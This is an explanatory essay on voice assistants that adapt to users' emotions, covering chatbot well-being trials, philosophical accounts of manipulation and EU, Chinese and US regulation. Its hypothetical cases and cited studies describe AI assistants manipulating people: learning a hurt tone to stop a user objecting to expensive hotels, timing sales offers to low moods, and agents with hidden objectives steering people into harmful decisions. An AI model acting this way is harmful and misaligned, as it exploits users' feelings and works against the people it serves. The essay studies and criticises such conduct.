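The evidence closest to everyday use of a voice assistant comes from a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the engaging voice was instructed to express feelings openly and "reflect the user's emotions when it feels right", while the neutral voice was instructed to keep an even tone whatever the user was feeling.

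The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that causes harm). In the revised version of the study, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of mode or topic.

A big difference between the modes is unlikely, given the size of the trial. With about 327 people in each mode, even a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or about 0.17 points on the study's 1-to-4 loneliness scale. But people talked for only about five minutes a day, most had never used a companion app, and average dependence was low at the start. The result may not apply to isolated people who talk to a companion for hours.

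Some accounts of the trial still repeat a finding from the first version of the paper, from March 2025, that people using either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those using text. That analysis compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the mode affected how long people talked: 4.35 minutes a day for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Someone who used text for six minutes a day was therefore keener than the average text user, whereas six minutes was typical for the engaging voice. If keener people tend to be lonelier, this comparison makes text look worse than it is.

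In the first version, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they were at the start. The researchers hadn't assigned them to talk for longer, so the chatbot may not have been the cause. People whose month was going badly for other reasons might have turned to it more.

The trial tested a voice instructed to respond to emotion, and ChatGPT didn't train on the participants' reactions during the study. Such training might still favour a voice that keeps people talking without helping them. Participants spent about 11% longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, with no detectable benefit on the four measures, so a developer who rewarded time spent would have chosen the engaging voice anyway.

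Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whom people wanted to talk to. After a month of daily conversations, people's preferences for discussing personal matters had shifted from humans towards AI, but only if their conversations had turned personal. This complicates learning a user's preferences, because using the assistant can change them.

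Voice studies from 2026 have mostly measured shorter-term effects. In *Beyond Words* (2026), people tried three voice-assistant personas in a laboratory. Their average mood rating was 5.22 with one persona and about 3.8 with each of the other two, and their stress also differed. An assistant's manner can therefore affect how users feel during a session. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026), which describes a tool for giving voice assistants a visible body, cites the null result of the month-long trial. It argues that researchers should test separately whether a voice sounds more human and whether it changes people's lives.

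### Measured benefits of responding to feelings

People often feel better after talking to a chatbot that responds to their feelings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companions relieved loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people rated short empathic messages from AI 0.55 standard deviations higher than those from humans, a medium-sized difference. Most raters didn't know who had written the messages. The table compares the main results by measure and length of time.

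| What people used | Measure | Time | Result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Loneliness | One session, and one week | Temporary relief | *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* |
| Wellness companion | Emotional and general well-being | Six weeks | Better than for students without the app | *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* |
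| Text chatbot with instructions to be empathetic | Felt empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction | Five minutes | Better than a human stranger, for people who had chosen AI | Shi and colleagues |
| Voice with instructions to reflect emotions | Loneliness and dependence | 28 days | No significant difference from a neutral voice or text | Fang and colleagues |

The results for AI companions are encouraging because studies compared them with real alternatives. Companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In one study, however, texting a companion daily helped less than texting a randomly assigned student or other peer daily. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

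These studies don't isolate the benefit of reading emotions. A companion differs from a task-focused assistant in many ways, including what people choose to discuss with it, and the six-week study compared having an app with not having one. Users could have felt heard because the chatbot responded sensibly to what they had typed. That would be a good reason to build kinder assistants, but not to infer feelings from a user's voice.

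Users' reactions to an AI can also depend on whether they wanted to talk to one. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Among people who talked to the AI, those who had preferred it rated it as more empathetic and enjoyed the conversation more. Yet a language model scored the AI's replies to both groups as equally empathetic. A system that learned from these reactions would treat equally empathetic replies as better or worse depending on whether the person had wanted to talk to an AI.

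Even people who had wanted a human became more willing to choose AI after talking to it for five minutes. Across both groups, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. They may have discovered something useful, or the latest experience may only have been fresh in their minds. The month-long trial makes it less likely that recency explains the whole change, but it doesn't show whether people were better off for changing their minds.

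Tests of systems that adapt to vocal emotion often measure something even narrower. *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adjusts its replies to the user's emotion. In one part of the evaluation, 20 people listened to a recorded request, read what the user was supposed to be feeling, and rated how well replies from seven systems suited that emotion. The requests were spoken neutrally, so this part didn't depend on reading emotion from a voice, and the raters weren't the people asking for help. To measure the benefit for users, a developer could give the same assistant to two randomly chosen groups, let it use tone for only one of them, and ask both groups several months later whether it had helped.

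## Where adapting to feelings becomes manipulation

An assistant that can tell how a user feels could use that knowledge to help her or to steer her. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, and their accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose a recogniser works well enough to make all four of these possible:

1. A caller to a pharmacy sounds confused, so the assistant slows down and repeats the dose.
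2. An airline cancels the driver's flight. She already sounds upset, so the assistant breaks the news gently.
3. A shopping assistant learns that a user sounds low on Sunday evenings and saves its offers for then.
4. A travel assistant earns a reward whenever a user accepts its suggestion. Over many trips, it learns that a slightly hurt tone makes her stop objecting to expensive hotels, and it uses that tone more often.

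The assistant can do all of this without making a false statement, so a rule against lying wouldn't separate the cases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as only one kind of manipulation, because true statements can mislead too. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane could tell you about real crashes. None of the cases is coercion either, because coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option and these users keep all of theirs.

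### Hidden influence

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. They meant influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). On their account, manipulators typically exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

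The Sunday evening offers fit this account well. The user sees an offer but doesn't know why it came when it did, so she can't take her mood into account the way she might take into account a salesperson's commission.

In an earlier account, the philosopher Alan Strudler described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. A developer can test for this by imagining that the assistant tells the user why it is adapting, and asking whether the adaptation would still work. "I'm speaking slowly because you sounded confused" might annoy a caller asking about a medicine dose, but she would still understand the answer. An assistant selling something would probably lose the sale if it said, "I'm offering you this now because you sound low."

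The main objection is that people often manipulate each other openly. Nagging and guilt trips can work even when the target knows what is going on. Some defenders of the account reply that the manipulator's intention is hidden, even if the influence isn't. This reply helps with the travel assistant, whose user can hear the hurt tone but doesn't know that training favoured it because it ended her objections. It doesn't help with a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what the teenager wants. A ban that covered only hidden influence would also permit an assistant that nagged openly.

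Defining manipulation by hiddenness can also include too much. Few people understand how their software works, so almost any assistant would count as manipulative if users had to understand its training. Carroll and colleagues list several things a person might not know, including how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, and even that it is operating, but they think it is unsettled which of these matter. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) concludes that hiddenness is a good proxy for manipulation on average, but relying on it sometimes backfires.

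### Influence that corrupts reasoning

Other philosophers look at how the influence affects a person's reasoning. People often say manipulation "bypasses" reason, but taken literally, this describes hypnosis better than it describes the travel assistant, whose user still thinks about the price of the hotel. A looser definition would count any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons. That would include dressing well for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulation.

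Robert Noggle proposed a more precise standard in 1996. He argued that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. In the cancelled flight example, if the assistant is gentle but the driver still learns that she must rebook within the hour, her beliefs are true and she may be calmer and better able to act. If the softening leaves her thinking that the airline will sort everything out, she has a false belief and worries too little.

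In Noggle's 1996 account, influence is manipulative only if it leads the target away from what the manipulator takes to be the ideals for belief and emotion. But an AI system may have no view about which emotions suit a cancelled flight. Jason Hanna and others instead ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is actually faulty, a test that is easier to apply to an assistant.

The hurt tone is harder to classify, because it may work by pressuring the user. The user might still believe, correctly, that the hotel is too expensive, but give in because objecting has become unpleasant. In 2025, Noggle extended his theory to cover such cases. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is one kind of mistake. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always induces a mistake, because giving in is sometimes reasonable,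 as when a person decides that the matter isn't worth an argument.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation may suit machines best. He thinks people manipulate when they don't care whether their method reveals good reasons to the person they are influencing. The travel assistant's reward has this flaw, since it is the same whether the user accepts because she has learned that the hotel is next to her meeting or because she is tired of sounding ungrateful. Training therefore favours whichever method gets users to accept more often.

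### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four properties that definitions of manipulation by AI might use and explain why each is difficult to measure, but they don't offer a definition of their own.

The first is incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through some feature of the user, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For an assistant that learns from tone, the path is

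reply → user's mood → tone of voice → recogniser's score → reward

This path does not exist if an assistant uses the driver's tone only to choose its wording and is rewarded for moving the meeting correctly.

Some researchers call certain features of a person a "delicate state", which the system should have no incentive to change. Moods are one of their examples, but a reward based on tone gives the system an incentive to change them. One proposed remedy is to train the system as if its output couldn't affect the delicate state. This remedy is awkward here because a developer who assumed that replies couldn't affect users' moods would have much less reason to learn from their tone.

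The risk of manipulation also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but it might over many. A travel assistant rewarded only for the next answer could still learn to use the hurt tone. If it is rewarded for a year of bookings, it also has an incentive to make the user rely on it.

The second property is intent. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never discover what works. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for systems that seem to plan how their behaviour will serve an objective, without implying that the systems are conscious or that their designers are blameless. Based on one definition they cite, a developer could test for intent by training a second copy of the travel assistant on simulated users who stop objecting when it sounds brisk. If that copy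 becomes brisk, the original's hurt tone is probably there to end objections. If both copies end up sounding hurt, the tone may be left over from other training data.

The third is covertness, or how unaware people are that a system is trying to change them. Asking them whether they are aware of this is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system or say yes only because the question suggests it.

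The fourth is harm. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. For the Sunday offers, that means comparing what the user bought with what she would have bought if the offers had come at random times. The right comparison isn't always obvious. A person's mood changes even without an assistant, so treating every change as harm would be wrong. It would also rule out useful systems, such as one that arranges maths exercises to build a student's confidence, which the student might well have asked for.

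The table compares the accounts on the four cases.

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it corrupt her reasoning? | Does training reward it? | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down for a confused caller | She can hear it, but may not know why | No, it helps her understand | Only if the company rewards calls that go well | Little, unless the caller wasn't confused |
| Softening bad news | Partly, since she may not know what a blunter version would have sounded like | Only if she underestimates the problem | Yes, if the reward depends on how she sounds afterwards | She may act too late |
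| Timing a sale to a low mood | Yes | Probably, because a passing mood makes the product seem more appealing | Yes, if sales count | Money spent on things she wouldn't otherwise have bought |
| Learning which tone ends objections | The tone is audible, but its purpose is hidden | Yes, if she gives in without changing her mind | Yes, directly | Higher prices, and less willingness to object |

The accounts mostly agree about the first and third cases. They differ more over an assistant that applies pressure openly and over news that is gently worded but complete. A developer can act before philosophers settle these differences. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether that feature is acceptable. For the travel assistant, that feature is a reward for silence.

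Even clear manipulation can sometimes be justified. Most philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can outweigh its wrongness. If someone calls an emergency line in a panic, an assistant could reasonably use a calming voice without first explaining why.

### The comparison with human tact

People constantly adjust their tone to each other, and most would be hard to live with if they didn't. Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" and argues that it isn't typically bad, though his definition is broad enough to include quietly putting an insecure person at ease. Sarah Buss also argues that manipulation and deception are often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. If a friend may soften bad news, it seems odd to forbid an assistant from doing so.

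A voice assistant has to speak in some tone, just as a surgeon has to mention either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate first, but its developer is still responsible for choosing a tone because of its effect on the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an analogy to answer a similar argument, that "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, are acceptable because some influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

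The comparison with tact is convincing for slow speech and for news delivered gently but in full. It is much weaker in the other two cases, for four reasons.

One difference between a shop assistant and a company using voice AI is scale. Suppose a hurt tone raises the share of customers who accept an offer from 10% to 11%. A seller would have to try the hurt tone and the usual tone on about 14,700 customers each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A shop assistant who serves 50 people a day would need more than two years of working days. A company with a million conversations a day could do it in under an hour, then use the better tone with everyone.

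An assistant can also store what worked on each user and use it again months later, when the user has forgotten the earlier conversation. By contrast, a salesperson who meets hundreds of people soon forgets which of them dislike conflict.

The interests an assistant serves can also conflict with the user's. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. A friend who softens bad news is usually thinking of the listener, while someone who talks to a car salesperson expects a sales pitch. A person who asks her own assistant for a hotel probably assumes it is working for her. Using her feelings to sell her a more expensive room therefore violates terms she had good reason to rely on.

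People can usually tell when someone is being tactful with them, and can resist it. If a friend's voice softens, the listener can guess why and say "just tell me". A user may not know that an assistant has inferred her mood, or that its tone is a response to that mood.

A human salesperson who held offers back for the evenings when a customer felt worst would also be manipulating her. The assistant lets a company do this more cheaply and reliably.

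### Consent and disclosure

Carroll and colleagues argue that an influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it. This gives developers a way to keep helpful adaptation. An assistant could ask the pharmacy caller whether she would like it to slow down, and it could let the driver choose in advance whether to hear bad news gently or bluntly.

A user can give meaningful consent only if she knows that a company is inferring her emotions and why. She learns much less from "Voice analysis is on" than from "We use your mood to decide when to show you offers". She also has to be able to refuse without losing the rest of the service. If a company wants her consent to influence her during low moods, it should ask when she isn't in one.

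Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people about the influence a platform has on them. The platform could ask how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But companies may not want to respect the answers. Using an assistant can also change the preferences it asks about, as Shi and colleagues found when people grew more willing to confide in AI.

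Disclosure can also come during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that shows people an AI's manipulative tactics while they talk to it, and tests whether this reduces how much their beliefs shift. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. Telling developers not to program manipulative tactics is not enough to prevent this. The paper cites an experiment in which AI agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even though nobody had told the agents which tactics to use.

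Disclosure protects users better from hidden influence than from pressure. A user who learns why the assistant sounds hurt may still feel uncomfortable saying no.

### How accuracy changes the risk

When an assistant misreads people's feelings, it wrongs them by treating them as something they aren't. If the recogniser mistakes a stutter or a foreign accent for confusion, the pharmacy's assistant will talk down to someone who understood perfectly, probably on every call. Someone mistakenly classified as upset may get vaguer news than she needs. A better recogniser would reduce these errors.

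Better recognition would also make exploitation more profitable. Suppose the Sunday shopper is low on 10% of evenings, and accepts 5% of offers when she is low and 2% otherwise. Offers sent at random times would succeed 2.3% of the time. Sending them only when a recogniser flags her as low would raise this to just 2.4% with a poor recogniser, which flags 55% of her low evenings and 45% of the others. With a good one, which flags 90% of her low evenings and 5% of the others, the rate would rise to 4%. Recognisers currently work poorly on ordinary speech, which probably gives people some protection from this kind of selling. The protection is uneven, because recognisers work much better on some voices than on others.

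The travel assistant doesn't need an accurate emotion recogniser. It only has to detect that the user has stopped objecting, which is easy to tell from her words. It could learn to exploit her dislike of conflict without representing that feeling correctly. Poor accuracy therefore protects people when a company deliberately targets a mood, but not when the assistant learns a tactic by trial and error during training.

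### When EU law treats a voice as emotional data

Under Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act, AI counts as an emotion recognition system if its purpose is to work out what people feel or intend from their biometric data (quoted in Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*).

The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a definition of biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Voice is one such characteristic. Recital 15 in the explanatory introduction to the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists voice and prosody among the features that systems use to identify people.

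A company might claim that a few measurements of pitch are too crude to count as biometric data, but the claim is probably weak. It would rely on Recital 14 of the AI Act, which ties the term to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (DATUREX, *Recital 14*, 2024). The GDPR's definition covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, but the AI Act's definition leaves out that condition.

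Recital 18 includes satisfaction in its list of emotions, according to the copy published by DATUREX (2024), a data protection firm. A system that infers from a user's tone whether she liked a reply therefore seems to qualify as an emotion recognition system. Detecting a raised voice or a whisper doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue doesn't count either. A car that detects a driver's tiredness to prevent an accident is therefore not an emotion recognition system, but one that infers she is fed up would be.

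Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition at work and school doesn't cover systems that infer emotions from written text, because text isn't biometric data, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The provider of a system that used only a transcript of speech could probably make the same argument. The law is therefore stricter about inferring emotions from tone than from words, although words have generally been the better guide to what people feel.

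Audio language models are harder to classify because they can respond to tone without producing an emotion label, so a developer might say that inferring emotions isn't the model's purpose. That claim would be hard to defend if the model writes down the user's emotion before replying, a step that improved some models' replies in Miller and colleagues' tests.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

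1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines apply "purposefully" to systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, although the word seems to require a human plan. They mention that a system can "game" training on human feedback in this way, which is close to what the travel assistant does. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so the company couldn't defend the hurt tone by saying it is audible. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against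 any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

The harm condition is more difficult to meet. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must still be significant, so slightly overcharging for a million hotel rooms might not qualify, while offering users high-interest loans on the evenings when they feel worst might. Another of the Commission's examples is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it, in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour.

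According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion". Slowing down for a confused caller should fall well short of this limit, because it improves her ability to decide.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An ordinary low mood isn't on that list. A user with long-term depression might have a stronger case if a court treated the depression as a disability.

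A sale that the AI Act allows can still break other laws. EU consumer law prohibits unfair practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and the authorities don't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's decision. Using recordings of a person's voice also needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

### Work, school and the duty to inform

The EU AI Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f), quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). Recital 44 gives the imbalance of power and the intrusiveness of these systems as grounds for the ban (copy published by DATUREX, 2024). An employee may find it hard to refuse a system her manager has installed, so her consent means less.

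A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, according to CMS. The ban wouldn't normally stop it from analysing its customers' voices, because they aren't at work when they call, but it would have to leave out the employees' side of the call. An employer that gave the driver an assistant able to read her mood could be breaking the ban, as could a school whose AI tutor adjusted to a pupil's tone of voice.

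Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act doesn't ban emotion recognition outside work and school. The Commission's guidelines class these other uses as high-risk. Companies that supply high-risk systems have to manage risks, check data quality and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, explains that whoever deploys an emotion recognition system must also inform the people exposed to it. This could leave a gap, because the Act exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. If the driver herself counted as the deployer of the assistant in her car, nobody would have to tell her that it was inferring emotions from her voice. A company that scores users' voices on its own servers to train its models would find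 it hard to argue that the users are the deployers, because it is using the recogniser for its own ends.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, delayed some of these rules. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The new dates for high-risk systems are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The first date applies to emotion recognition, and the second to AI built into regulated products.

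| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | February 2, 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and school | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 |

For most of 2027, then, a company can offer a voice assistant that infers customers' feelings without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it tells customers about the inference and obeys the bans and the GDPR. Breaking a ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so large.

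The Omnibus also allows more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. For example, a company that deploys a recogniser could use health data to check whether the recogniser misreads people with Parkinson's disease. The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That would cover many voice assistants from the largest AI companies.

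### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates emotional relationships with AI more directly. On April 10, 2026, five government bodies published interim measures on human-like AI services in response to risks such as emotional dependency and psychological harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on July 15. Their stated aims also include protecting national security and the public interest, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

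The rules apply to services that simulate human personality traits and provide sustained emotional interaction, whether through text, images, audio or video (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* lists exclusions for customer service, workplace assistants, education platforms and scientific research. The pharmacy's phone line would probably be exempt, and so might the travel and shopping assistants, unless they also offered companionship.

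China requires providers of companion services to look for signs of emotional distress, intervene in a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over data from their conversations. The duty to look for distress contrasts sharply with the EU's approach, which treats inferring emotions from a voice as a risk in itself, although providers could often detect distress from a user's words instead. A companion that read distress accurately could better help users but also better exploit them, so the limits on use and the control over data are important safeguards.

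### US state laws

Just Security describes American state law on AI companions as fragmented and focused on protecting children and preventing suicide. It argues that the US should learn from China's rule and treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages, ideally through federal law.

California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law exempts stand-alone smart speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship over many conversations nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker that remembered its owner's moods and adapted to them could lose this exemption. An Illinois law passed the same year bars licensed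 therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions.

General consumer law is more likely to cover Sunday evening offers or expensive hotels, which neither law is aimed at. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, according to Carroll and colleagues, but courts still treat intent as important evidence and have little precedent for finding it in an algorithm. Courts also usually ask how a reasonable person would have reacted to an advertisement. That question is hard to answer when an assistant has chosen the words, tone and moment for one user, and the company may have no record of what she heard.
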